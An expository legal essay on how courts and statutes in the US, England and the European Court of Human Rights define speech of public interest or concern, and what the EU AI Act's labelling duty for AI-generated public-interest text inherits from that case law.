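# How law has drawn the line around public interest speech and what AI rules inherit

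## What the public interest line does in law

The public interest line is any legal test that makes a result depend on whether speech concerns a matter of public interest. Courts developed such tests mainly in disputes over reputation and privacy, where free speech conflicts with the interests of the person written about. Legislatures later wrote versions of these tests into statutes. The European Union's AI Act also uses the line. Since 2 August 2026, it has required a label on some AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

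A local newspaper might use a language model to write an article about a town council's vote to sell a playing field. The article names the councillor who proposed the sale, reports that the buyer had lent the councillor money, and mentions in passing that the councillor is getting divorced. If the buyer sued over the reported loan, a court would ask whether the loan existed and how carefully the newspaper had checked. A regulator checking whether the article needed an AI label would ask whether a human editor had read the text before publication. Both would also have to ask whether the article concerns a matter of public interest.

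The vote is easy to classify as a matter of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of the AI Act, give almost the same example: an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article on a town council decision needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The divorce is harder to classify because it may have nothing to do with the sale, or it may explain why the councillor needed money. The consequences of classifying something as a matter of public interest also depend on which law applies, because the line serves four different purposes.

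### Four jobs

In American defamation law, a claimant must prove more when the speech is on a matter of public interest. Defamation is a claim over a statement that damages someone's reputation. Under the old common law, courts presumed such a statement false, and the publisher had to prove it true to escape liability. In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court removed that presumption where someone seeks damages from the media over speech of public concern. A newspaper had linked a chain of beer and soft-drink stores to organised crime, and the Court held that even a private person must prove such statements false and show that the newspaper was at fault. The buyer of the playing field would therefore have to prove that there was no loan. The Court added that the Constitution may leave some of the older rules in place when the claimant is a private person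 and the speech is on a private matter.

Section 76-a of New York's Civil Rights Law, *Actions involving public petition and participation; when actual malice to be proven* (New York State Senate, 2020), requires more. A claimant needs clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which American lawyers call "actual malice". The buyer would have to prove the newspaper's state of mind only because of the article's topic, which the statute defines very broadly as "any subject other than a purely private matter".

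English law uses the public interest line to define a defence to defamation. Section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013* protects defendants who show that the statement was on a matter of public interest, or formed part of a statement on one, and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A newspaper can win this way even if what it published was false, but it has to prove both points.

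In other areas of law, the line creates an exception to a ban. The oldest example concerns true facts, for which defamation offers no remedy. *Publicity Given to Private Life* (1977), a section of the American Law Institute's summary of American injury law, describes a privacy claim against anyone who publicises another person's private life, if the matter would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and "is not of legitimate concern to the public". Lawyers call that last condition the newsworthiness test. The claim also requires communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the fact is bound to become public knowledge, whereas one listener is enough for defamation. The newspaper's sentence about the divorce clearly reaches that many people, so the councillor's claim would depend on whether the detail was highly offensive and whether the public had a legitimate reason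 to know it.

The U.S. Congress followed the same pattern in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. For images of adults, publication is a crime only if what the image depicts "is not a matter of public concern". The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), traces that phrase to the Supreme Court's free speech cases. It also notes that the government must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor must therefore prove that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern, and doubt on that point favours the accused.

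In all of these laws, a finding of public interest helps the publisher. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a public interest topic instead triggers a legal duty for the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. In the example, the deployer is the newspaper.

This fourth job is new to AI law but not to law in general. From 1949, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to cover important controversial issues and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity on air. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters, abandoned the general doctrine in 1987.

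### Why publishers would change sides

In libel and privacy cases, publishers benefit from a broad definition of the public interest, and the people they write about benefit from a narrow one. In one New York suit reproduced on FindLaw, the defendants argued that the *Daily Mail*'s coverage concerned matters of public interest and that the claimant therefore had to show actual malice. In *Zeitlin v Cohan*, also in New York, a business executive argued that an article about his resignation intruded on a "purely private" romance, but lost.

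A labelling duty reverses these positions. Text outside the category needs no label, so a deployer who wants to avoid labelling benefits from a narrow reading of the category. This is an inference from the structure of the rules, not from evidence of how publishers have behaved under the AI Act.

The fairness doctrine offers some support for it. In 1972 the American network NBC broadcast a documentary on workers who had lost their pensions. A pressure group, Accuracy in Media, complained that the programme was one-sided. As the D.C. Circuit recounts in *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1974), NBC replied that the documentary had not concerned a controversial issue of public importance, because it had shown some problems in some pension plans and nobody disputed that those problems existed. Yet the programme included interviews with two senators and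 won a Peabody Award, and in a libel suit NBC would surely have stressed how much its subject mattered to the public. The court ruled for NBC but later vacated its judgment, so the episode is better evidence of what a broadcaster will argue than of what the law was. NBC's argument also relied on the word "controversial", which the AI Act does not use.

Lobbying over the AI Act suggests the same, although it mostly concerned deepfakes, which have their own labelling duty in the same article. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, joined private broadcasters in asking for a narrower definition. Its *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) asked for the duty to cover only content with a real risk of deception. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) was more open about the commercial concerns.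 Its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) said that a label on an advertisement "risks deterring customers" because they could not tell whether AI had altered the product or only the background.

The incentive to argue that a text is not a matter of public interest is probably weak for a newspaper with working editors, because the editorial exception already exempts text from the label if a human has properly reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The incentive is stronger for publishers who save money by skipping the review, though even they would struggle to argue that a council vote is a private matter. Disputes are more likely over borderline cases. The European Commission places an article comparing the effects of diets on a disease inside the category, and ordinary product descriptions outside it unless they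 include claims on subjects such as health. A company that sells food supplements through unreviewed AI-written articles therefore has an obvious reason to call them product descriptions.

### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

Phrases such as "public interest" and "public concern" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. Legal theorists call such a test a standard, whereas a bright-line rule depends on facts that anyone can check. The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains both. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the offence of publishing an image of someone under 18 has no public concern element, so the deadline and the person's age can be checked without a judgment about public concern. When the image shows an adult, the court has to apply the public concern standard. People can disagree about almost every word of the Supreme Court's definition,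 which, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, includes "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community".

The choice between rules and standards is partly a matter of cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. When lawmakers write a rule, they work out most of what the law requires in advance, whereas a standard leaves people to predict what a judge will later decide. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them.

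Deciding what counts as "public interest" is a very different task under a duty than under a protection. A libel court interprets the term for one article, after publication, with lawyers arguing both sides. A deployer has to decide before publication, because the label must be there when the first reader sees the text, and has to decide again for each new text. A website that publishes a thousand unreviewed AI-written items a day would have to make a thousand such decisions daily, most of them easy.

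A bright-line rule would make each decision easier but would produce some odd results. Suppose the AI Act required a label on any AI-generated text that names an elected official. The playing field article would need a label, and so would a notice that the mayor had won a gardening prize. A report on lead in the town's drinking water would not need one if it named no official. The gardening notice would be a false positive, an item wrongly included in the category, and the water report would be a false negative, an item wrongly left out. A standard could handle both texts sensibly, but it also produces errors when the person applying it misjudges a text.

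Who pays for an error depends on the job the line is doing.

| | False positive: a private matter counts as public interest | False negative: a public interest matter counts as private |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection** (libel, privacy, exception to a ban) | The person written about or shown may lose a good claim, or the protection of the ban | The publisher may pay damages or face prosecution, and others may keep quiet |
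| **Duty** (AI label) | The deployer labels text that needed no label, and readers see one more notice | Readers see AI-generated text without the notice the law meant them to have |

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Hepps*, although the uncertainty there was about truth, not topic. When the evidence cannot show whether a statement is true, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some people will lose good claims over false statements if the claimant bears it, and some publishers will pay damages for true statements if the publisher does. The Court accepted that nobody could know how many cases of each kind there would be. On matters of public concern, it put the burden on claimants to protect true speech, even though some good claims would fail as a result.

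New York's legislature also told courts to read "public interest" broadly. Treating doubtful cases as public interest makes sense in libel law if the aim is to protect speech, but in a labelling law it imposes a duty on more speakers. That may still be the right choice, since a label is a much lighter burden than a damages award, and readers can't easily tell when a required label is missing. But needless labels can harm readers as well as burden deployers. The EBU warned that people will stop noticing the labels if they appear everywhere. If so, labelling too many texts would make the labels less effective where readers need them most. The EBU's members have an interest in fewer labels, so its prediction should be checked against evidence rather than dismissed.

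### Five views and three questions

Courts, legislatures and critics have taken five main views on how to draw the line. The first is that editors should decide what is news and judges should rarely overrule them. The second, developed most by the European Court of Human Rights, is that judges should weigh how far a publication contributes to a debate of general interest. The third is that the publisher's conduct matters more than the topic, an idea already present in the English requirement of reasonable belief. The fourth, held by people who distrust open-ended judgement, is that statutes should list the topics that count. The fifth and most sceptical is that subject matter should not trigger legal duties at all, because officials would then have to decide which subjects matter to the public.

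These views differ on three questions. The first is predictability, or whether a publisher can tell before publication which side of the line a text will fall on. The second is scale, because a test that works for one lawsuit may fail when someone has to apply it to millions of items. The third is avoidance, or how easily a publisher can escape a duty by changing a text's form or paperwork while readers receive much the same thing.

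## The view that editors decide what is news

*Virgil v. Time, Inc.* (1975) was a privacy case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Lawyers for the magazine publisher Time, Inc. argued that if a publisher has to pay damages for a true story because a judge thinks it was not news, the government is deciding what people may read. They wrote that a press that depends on "a governmental determination as to what facts are of 'public interest'" "is not free at all". They accepted that judges could intervene, but only where an editor had clearly abused the discretion to publish.

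Another argument for this view is that newspaper coverage of a subject is good evidence that it concerns the public. Editors make their living by working out what readers care about, and they lose readers when they get it wrong, whereas judges have less evidence to rely on. The American Law Institute accepted part of this argument in its summary of injury law. Amy Gajda, a law professor and former journalist, notes in a 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the summary treats publishers' own decisions as helping to define what is news, even when a story's appeal is "more or less deplorable".

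### How privacy law came to defer

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who launched American privacy law, wanted much less deference to editors than this. In 1890 they proposed that the law generally stop the press from publishing details of a person's private life that had no legitimate connection with fitness for public office.

Fifty years later, in *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940), the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, declined to go that far. William James Sidis had lectured to mathematicians at eleven and graduated from Harvard at sixteen, then spent his adult life avoiding attention and working as a clerk. In 1937 *The New Yorker* found him in a rented room in Boston and described his untidiness, his odd laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. The judges called the article "merciless" and conceded that it would fail Warren and Brandeis's test, but they ruled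 for the magazine. They reasoned that readers could legitimately want to know whether the prodigy had fulfilled his early promise. They also observed that people like to discuss the misfortunes of their neighbours and of public figures, and thought it unwise to stop the press from printing what the community plainly wanted to talk about.

The judges based what the law should protect on what people read, but they accepted that some revelations might be "so intimate and so unwarranted" that they would outrage the community's sense of decency. They declined to say whether newsworthiness was always a complete defence. They were also partly guessing, because Sidis had sued under the law of five states whose courts had never discussed the question.

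The American Law Institute turned the case law into a general rule in 1977, in section 652D of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A claim requires publicity about someone's private life that is both highly offensive to a reasonable person and of no legitimate concern to the public. The institute warned that nobody had yet established whether liability for true statements was compatible with the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press. It is now revising its rules on both privacy and defamation, but the first draft described on its news site, The ALI Adviser, deals with defamation.

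A draft of section 652D was already available when the Ninth Circuit decided *Virgil*. Mike Virgil was known as the most daring body surfer at the Wedge, a dangerous California beach. He gave interviews to *Sports Illustrated*, then withdrew his consent when he learned that the article would cover more than surfing. The magazine published the article anyway and reported that he had put out a cigarette in his mouth, that he ate insects, and that he used to injure himself deliberately so he could collect unemployment money and go surfing.

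Time argued that the First Amendment protected the article because it was true. The judges rejected this argument because it would make privacy depend on "the taste and discretion of the press". They instead adopted the Institute's limit, under which publicity loses its protection when it becomes "a morbid and sensational prying into private lives for its own sake". They added that a jury should apply this limit whenever reasonable people could disagree about the result, because the limit depends on community standards.

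Virgil still lost when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied the new limit in *Virgil v. Sports Illustrated* (1976) and ruled for Time without a trial. The judge found the stories unflattering but not morbid. He held that even morbid facts would have been protected, because the magazine had used them to explain why Virgil surfed so dangerously. He saw no compelling reason to print Virgil's real name, but said that compelling need was not the test. He warned journalists against "rummaging" through someone's private life on the pretext of explaining a sport. But in practice the words "for its own sake" gave editors a great deal of room, since an editor can usually offer some journalistic reason for including a detail.

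### The article or the private fact

A court that defers to editors still has to choose what to classify. In *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court classified the article as a whole. A Jacksonville weekly had printed the full name of a woman who reported a rape. A trainee had copied the name from a police report that the sheriff's department left in its pressroom. Florida law barred the mass media from publishing it. The woman testified that a man then phoned her mother and threatened to rape the daughter again, and that she had to move to a new home. A jury awarded her $100,000.

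The Court overturned the award. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains true information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish publication only to serve "a state interest of the highest order". The justices found that the article as a whole was publicly significant because it concerned a violent crime and its investigation. They did not ask whether the woman's name was significant too. On this approach, the councillor's divorce would count as a matter of public significance because it appeared in an article about the sale of a playing field.

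The ruling was narrow in other ways. The Court relied heavily on the government's own release of the name and left open whether a state could ever punish a newspaper for naming a rape victim. It also objected that Florida's law imposed liability automatically, whereas a claim under section 652D requires a finding that the particular disclosure was highly offensive.

California's highest court looked at the private facts themselves. In June 1990 Ruth Shulman's car left a highway and overturned, pinning her underneath. A camera operator came with the rescue helicopter, and the flight nurse wore a microphone, which recorded Shulman asking whether she was dreaming and saying "I just want to die". The accident left her paraplegic. Three months later she was still in hospital when her son phoned to tell her to turn on the television, because a documentary series was showing the rescue.

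In *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.* (1998), the Shulmans conceded that road accidents and emergency services were matters of public interest. The Supreme Court of California found it harder to decide whether that interest extended to Ruth Shulman's words and appearance. It held that when a private person is caught up in a public event, the facts disclosed must have a logical link to the newsworthy subject. Even with such a link, the disclosure may lose protection if it is far more intrusive than its relevance justifies.

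The court found that Shulman's words were linked to the programme's subject because it was largely about the nurse, whose job included calming a frightened and confused patient. Shulman argued that viewers could have understood the rescue without hearing her despair. The judges replied that her words did not have to be necessary to the story, and that courts could not "sit as superior editors of the press". Her claim over the broadcast failed, but the court allowed a separate claim over the filming and recording to go ahead because the producers had no special freedom in how they gathered their material.

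The link test handles the councillor's divorce better than the *Florida Star* approach. If the article reports that the councillor needed money for a settlement when the buyer made the loan, the divorce helps to explain the vote. If the article mentions the divorce only to make the story livelier, the link is weak. But the result can depend on how a court describes the subject. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Courts wrestle with defining newsworthiness in privacy cases* compares two California decisions. In 1983 an appeal court held that it was not newsworthy that a student president was transgender, because this had nothing to do with her fitness for the post. A year later the same court held that it was newsworthy that a man who had helped to save President Ford's life was gay, partly because his heroism contradicted a stereotype. The court found a link in the second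 case by treating attitudes to gay people as part of the story.

### Publication as proof

The Supreme Court of California also identified the main logical problem with deference to editors. "Newsworthy" can mean that people are interested in something, or that their interest deserves respect. If it means only that people are interested, publication would itself prove that the publication was lawful, because publishers rarely print things they expect nobody to read, and the privacy claim would disappear. If it means only that the interest deserves respect, judges become guardians of public taste. The court sought a middle position by protecting a publication if some reasonable members of the community could have a legitimate interest in it, but a judge must still decide which interests are legitimate.

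Gajda gives an example of the problem with treating anything that interests an audience as news. About 17 million people reportedly watched a video of a sportscaster whom someone had secretly filmed naked through a hotel peephole. Nobody defending editorial judgment would want to call that video news just because so many people watched it.

A defender of deference can answer that publication is evidence of public concern, not proof of it. Gajda once proposed a way to test that evidence, according to the Illinois News Bureau, a university press office. Courts would hold journalists liable only when their peers widely agreed that the coverage had crossed a line, and journalists could defend themselves by pointing to similar stories from legitimate news organisations. This would stop a publisher from proving its case merely by publishing. It would not help when the whole profession behaves badly,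 because journalists could defend a bad practice by showing that it was common.

### Publishing without an editor

Peer review of that kind requires a profession to consult. In an interview with TalksOnLaw, Gajda recalled that newsrooms once had several layers of review before anything aired, and that someone would always ask whether a story was defamatory or invaded privacy. Judges who deferred to a newspaper could assume somebody there had already weighed the harm. They have much less reason to defer to a person who posts intimate pictures of a former partner, because that person's decision to publish is not evidence that the pictures are of public concern.

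Automation weakens the argument further. *Making News* (Carroll, 2019), a law review article on newsworthiness and privacy, described algorithms and their creators as a "liminal press" that helps define what is newsworthy. If software chooses a topic, writes the text and posts it, publication may not reflect any editor's judgment that the topic is news. A system designed to attract readers may provide evidence of what people click on, but the California court refused to treat popularity alone as legitimate concern.

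Courts could defer only to professional newsrooms, but they would then have to decide who belongs to the press. The *Florida Star* ruling suggests that American judges would be uneasy about that. The U.S. Supreme Court objected, among other things, that Florida punished the mass media for publishing a victim's name but not an individual who maliciously spread it among her neighbours. The Court wanted the ban to apply evenly to small and large publishers. But it was objecting to a special burden on the media, so the ruling does not settle whether the media may have a special privilege.

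### Whether courts still defer

In *The First Amendment Bubble*, Gajda (2015) argues that American courts have become more protective of privacy as the internet has made news harder to distinguish from titillation, and that the backlash now hurts mainstream journalists. The book opens with the website Gawker's video of the wrestler Hulk Hogan in a private sexual encounter.

In her later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she contrasts two other cases. An Oklahoma television station broadcast 39 seconds of a video that a rapist had made of his crime, with the victim's body obscured. The victim sued and lost. The trial court found that the footage had news value because it proved that the attacker was identifiable and had filmed the rape, and the court declined to edit the broadcast after it had aired.

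Two years later, in 2008, a court was much stricter with NBC. The network's programme *To Catch a Predator* filmed men who tried to meet adults posing online as children. One of the men, a county prosecutor, killed himself as police arrived to arrest him, and his sister sued. Ethics codes had given judges a reason to trust journalists, but this court held that a reasonable jury could find that NBC had violated the Society of Professional Journalists' code, including by "pandering to lurid curiosity". The society now says in a statement attached to its code that the code is not legally enforceable.

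The contrast is imperfect because the sister's claim was for emotional distress and the court was also troubled by NBC's influence over the police. A Utah case is more relevant, although the defendant was not a newsroom. According to Justia's summary of *Judge v. Saltz Plastic Surgery, P.C.* (2016), the state's Supreme Court adopted the requirement that a private fact must not be of legitimate public concern, but held that it could not dismiss the claim before trial because facts were in dispute.

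The Columbia Journalism Review's *How the First Amendment applies to Jennifer Lawrence* (2014) says that Gajda's book overstates the threat to press freedom. Its reviewer concludes that a court could, without damaging the First Amendment, reject a newsworthiness defence from a blogger who posted hacked nude photographs of Lawrence. The reviewer adds that Gajda would probably agree about that case, but that she fears many such rulings would gradually weaken protection for serious journalism. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, reports that courts generally take a broad view of newsworthiness and defer to the media. A review of Gajda's book on Jotwell, a site where academics recommend legal scholarship, suggests that both accounts could be right, because Supreme Court precedent still strongly favours the press while lower courts have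 begun to move back towards privacy.

Gajda herself wants limits on deference. She has since suggested that courts should refuse newsworthiness protection for nudity, sexual detail and medical information when they are gratuitous. She admits that "gratuitous" is partly subjective.

### Asking who made the decision

Letting publishers decide what concerns the public works badly when the law imposes a duty on public interest speech. A publisher could avoid an AI label by deciding that its text did not concern the public.

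Rule-makers can still give weight to editorial judgment by checking who exercised it, not whether they were right. The test would be whether a person read the text before publication, with the power to reject it, and whether someone is responsible for the result. Text that passes could be exempt from labeling, as in the AI Act's editorial exception. Alternatively, the rule could require a label on any AI-generated text that fails. A website that publishes a thousand unreviewed items a day would then label both a report on lead in the drinking water and a notice about the mayor's gardening prize, without having to classify either by topic.

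But the rule would have to depend on the particular text as well as the organisation. *The Florida Star* had a policy against naming victims of sexual offences, yet it still printed the woman's name.

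## The view that judges should weigh the contribution to public debate

Supporters of a second view want judges to ask what a publication adds to public debate, and to give it more protection the more it adds. One reason is that editors who decide what counts as news also earn money from the decision. In 1997 the German magazine *Neue Post* published photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco tripping over an obstacle at a beach club. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the photographs were apparently taken in secret from several hundred metres away. The magazine presumably expected readers to enjoy them, but people can enjoy a picture of someone falling over without learning anything useful to them as citizens.

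They also argue that privacy and free speech should start with equal weight. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, declared in 1998 that the two rights are not "in any hierarchical order, since they are of equal value". If so, a judge can't presume that either right wins and needs some reason to prefer one in each case. The contribution to debate is a good candidate because it is the usual reason for giving the press special protection. People who govern themselves need information about public affairs, and an article that gives them none has a weaker claim to override somebody's privacy.

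American judges accept the argument about self-government, but they give speech on public issues special protection from the outset rather than starting with equal weight for speech and competing interests. Their disputes are therefore mostly about which speech qualifies.

### Content, form and context

The U.S. Supreme Court set out its test for public concern in a case about an office questionnaire. Sheila Myers had been a prosecutor in New Orleans for five and a half years when the district attorney, Harry Connick, decided to transfer her to another section of the criminal court. She objected, wrote 14 questions that night about how the office was run, and gave them to 15 colleagues the next morning. A deputy warned Connick of a "mini-insurrection", and Connick dismissed her.

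In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), the Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four. The majority held that when public employees speak only on matters of personal interest, federal courts should not normally review how their employers react. Judges must decide whether speech concerns the public by examining its "content, form, and context". The majority found that only one of Myers's questions did: Question 11, which asked whether prosecutors felt pressured to work in the campaigns of candidates the office supported. Such pressure can violate employees' constitutional rights, and the public has an interest in government jobs depending on merit.

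The questions about morale, trust in named supervisors and the need for a grievance committee did not count as speech on a matter of public concern. The majority saw them as extensions of Myers's quarrel over her transfer, and thought the public would have learned from them only that one employee was unhappy. It accepted that the same subjects might be of general interest in other circumstances. But Myers had written the questions straight after her transfer notice, to "gather ammunition" against her superiors, and the majority counted this against her.

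Justice Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, objected to this use of context. He agreed that how and where an employee speaks can show whether the speech disrupted the office, but he thought it had no bearing on whether the subject concerns the public. He accused the majority of counting context twice. He would have upheld the trial judge's finding, based on the questionnaire as a whole, that the effective running of a prosecutor's office was a public matter.

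Because Question 11 touched on a public matter, the Court weighed Myers's interest in speaking against Connick's interest in running his office. It found her interest too limited and upheld her dismissal, but added that an employer might need stronger reasons if the speech "more substantially involved matters of public concern". For government employees, then, the degree of public concern still matters even once speech counts as touching on a public matter.

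Two years later the Court applied the same test to a libel claim. In 1976 the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a building contractor in Vermont, had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, a former employee of the contractor had filed. A 17-year-old school student whom the agency paid to read bankruptcy filings had confused the two, and nobody at the agency checked with the company before sending the report. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages (presumed damages require no proof of actual loss) and $300,000 in punitive damages.

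The Supreme Court had already ruled that, in cases of public concern, claimants could not receive presumed or punitive damages without proving actual malice. In *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), it decided by five votes to four that this restriction did not apply to a credit report. Only three justices joined the lead opinion. Chief Justice Burger and Justice White agreed that the report was not a matter of public concern, but each wrote separately that the Court should abandon the restriction altogether.

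The lead opinion relied on the report's narrow purpose and audience, since it served only the agency and its customers and went to five subscribers who had promised to keep it confidential. The three justices also thought damages were unlikely to silence a business that made money from credit reports and whose customers had no use for false ones. They refused to treat all credit reports as private, because the result would depend on each report's content, form and context. A newspaper that falsely reported the bankruptcy of a town's largest employer would have a much better claim to the stronger protection.

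The Court gave its fullest definition of public concern in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). The definition covers political, social or other concerns of the community, and any subject of legitimate news interest, meaning one "of general interest and of value and concern to the public". The justices admitted that the boundaries were "not well defined" and said they kept protection broad so that courts would not become "inadvertent censors".

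The case involved the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation in Kansas that believes God kills American soldiers because the country tolerates homosexuality. Seven of its members picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They followed police instructions and stood about 1,000 feet from the church holding the funeral. Snyder's father saw only the tops of the signs that day and read them on the television news that night. He sued, and a jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge reduced. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that he could recover nothing.

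The majority found that the content of the signs, though crude, addressed public issues, including the country's moral conduct and scandals among Catholic clergy. The church had displayed them beside a public street to reach as many people as possible, whereas the credit report was confidential. The context, a funeral, made the words more hurtful. But the church had been spreading the same message long before it heard of Matthew Snyder, and it had no earlier quarrel with his family that the protest might have been a cover for. A few signs, such as "You're Going to Hell", may have been about the Snyders, but the majority held that these did not change the protest's "overall thrust and dominant theme".

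The two cases suggest that American judges classify mixed speech by its main purpose. Myers's grievance counted as a private matter even though it included one public question, and Westboro's protest was still public speech despite a few personal signs. Like the *Florida Star* ruling, that approach would favour the newspaper with the playing field story.

Chief Justice Roberts protected the picketing even though he conceded that its contribution to public discourse "may be negligible". Justice Breyer joined the ruling but raised a harder case, in which someone draws attention to a public cause by revealing the most intimate details of a private person's life. He did not think the decision left states powerless to protect that person. Justice Alito, the only dissenter, wrote that a commitment to open debate did not license a "vicious verbal assault" on a grieving father who was not a public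 figure.

### A debate of general interest

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that countries have breached the European Convention. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Princess Caroline complained under Article 8 that Germany had failed to protect her from photographers. German courts had classified her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence". Magazines could therefore publish pictures of her daily life outside her home unless she proved that she had withdrawn to a secluded place.

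The judges ruled unanimously for the princess in *Von Hannover*. The photographs showed her riding, shopping, cycling, skiing, and falling over at the beach club. They appeared beside articles with titles such as "Pure happiness". The judges held that the "decisive factor" in balancing the right to privacy against freedom of expression should be the contribution the photographs and articles made to "a debate of general interest". They found no such contribution, because the princess held no official post and the coverage was entirely about her private life.

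The judges distinguished this coverage from reporting on how politicians do their jobs. Politicians' private lives can also be of public interest. In an earlier case about a book by President Mitterrand's doctor, the European Court of Human Rights had held that the public interest in Mitterrand's presidency increasingly outweighed medical confidentiality as time passed.

Two judges agreed with the result in the princess's case but doubted the reasoning. Judge Cabral Barreto considered her a public figure and thought that information about her life did contribute to a debate of general interest, which he said need not be political. He cited the amount of media coverage she received as evidence of public interest, an argument that would have favored Time in *Virgil*. Judge Zupančič wanted to ask whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and complained that courts had "made a fetish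 of the freedom of the press" under American influence.

Cabral Barreto identified a difficulty in deciding what counts as public debate. Judges who count only politics will undervalue sport, entertainment and much of ordinary social life. But if they accept heavy coverage as enough to show general interest, editors will again decide what qualifies.

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, had faced a similar problem a few weeks earlier in *Campbell v MGN* (2004). The *Daily Mirror* had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous, with details of her treatment and photographs of her outside a meeting. Campbell had publicly denied taking drugs, so she accepted that the newspaper could correct the record by reporting that she was addicted and having treatment. She objected to the rest, and won by three votes to two. The five judges broadly agreed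 on the principles but disagreed about how much the extra details intruded and how much freedom journalists needed to make a legitimate story convincing.

Baroness Hale, one of the majority, ranked kinds of speech by their value in a democracy. She put political speech at the top because people need it to take part in public life. She also gave high value to intellectual, educational and artistic speech, partly because it helps individuals develop. She could not see how intimate details of a fashion model's private life served any of these purposes. Private information also varies in importance, and she took the details of Campbell's treatment seriously because they concerned Campbell's health and exposing them could set back her recovery.

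A ranking like this gives judges something more definite to weigh than "public interest", but many articles contain more than one kind of speech. The *Mirror*'s story both corrected a falsehood and exposed medical treatment. The Lords separated the story into its parts, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had separated Myers's questions. Separating the parts did not settle what each was worth, and English judges later disagreed over the value of freedom to criticise a celebrity's private conduct.

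### The criteria of 2012

On 7 February 2012 the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears the European court's most important cases, decided two disputes from Germany and set out criteria for the balancing. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012), the publisher of the newspaper *Bild* challenged a ban on its reports about a television actor's arrest and later conviction for possessing drugs. The actor was famous for playing a police superintendent, and police had arrested him at the Munich beer festival, according to *Axel Springer AG v Germany*, a case summary by 5RB, a group of media barristers. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Axel Springer and Von Hannover* (2012) reports that German courts had put his personality rights first even though nobody disputed the facts.

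The Grand Chamber ruled for the publisher by 12 votes to 5. It used six criteria:

- the contribution to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- the person's conduct before publication
- how the publisher obtained the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- the severity of the penalty

The other case was *Von Hannover v. Germany (no. 2)* (2012). The judges used four of the criteria from *Axel Springer* and a fifth, the circumstances in which the photographs were taken. They did not list the severity of the penalty. Princess Caroline and her husband, Prince Ernst August von Hannover, had relied on the 2004 judgment to seek bans on more holiday pictures, three of which had appeared in the magazine *Frau im Spiegel*.

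| Photograph | Article beside it | Final result in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 2002: the couple walking in St. Moritz | Her father, Prince Rainier, is ill and his children take turns to look after him | Allowed |
| 2003: the couple walking in St. Moritz | "Royal fun in the snow" | Banned |
| 2004: the couple on a chairlift in Zürs | She will open the Rose Ball in Monaco, and her husband has celebrated his 50th birthday | Banned |

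The couple complained to the European court about the 2002 picture, which another magazine had also published in the same or a virtually identical version. German judges applied the same ideas to very similar images when they banned the 2003 and 2004 pictures.

The German courts distinguished between the pictures by their contribution to debate. They accepted that the illness of a reigning prince was a matter of general interest, and that the press could report how his children combined looking after him with going on holiday. The 2002 picture contributed nothing by itself, but it illustrated that report. The 2003 article was only about a skiing holiday. Its publisher argued that readers were interested in the princess's fashionable ski suit, but the German Constitutional Court did not consider this a public interest, and the article had not mentioned the suit. The 2004 article discussed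 the Rose Ball, which may have been an event of general interest, but its picture showed a chairlift and had no link with the ball. The European Court of Human Rights found the German treatment of Rainier's illness reasonable, and agreed that the 2002 picture contributed to a debate "at least to some degree".

The couple's fame also favoured the magazines. In 2004 the European judges had called the princess a "private" individual (the quotation marks are theirs) because she had no official functions. In 2012 they said she and her husband were "undeniably very well known" and that courts must regard them as public figures, whatever functions she had. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The subject of the pictures, however, favoured the couple, because the German judges treated a celebrity's holidays as part of the core of private life.

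The couple said that they had never sought publicity for their private life and had always fought unlawful publication. This prior conduct should have helped them, but the Grand Chamber did not discuss it when it applied its criteria. In *Campbell*, the claimant's earlier conduct mattered a great deal because her denials gave the *Mirror* something to correct.

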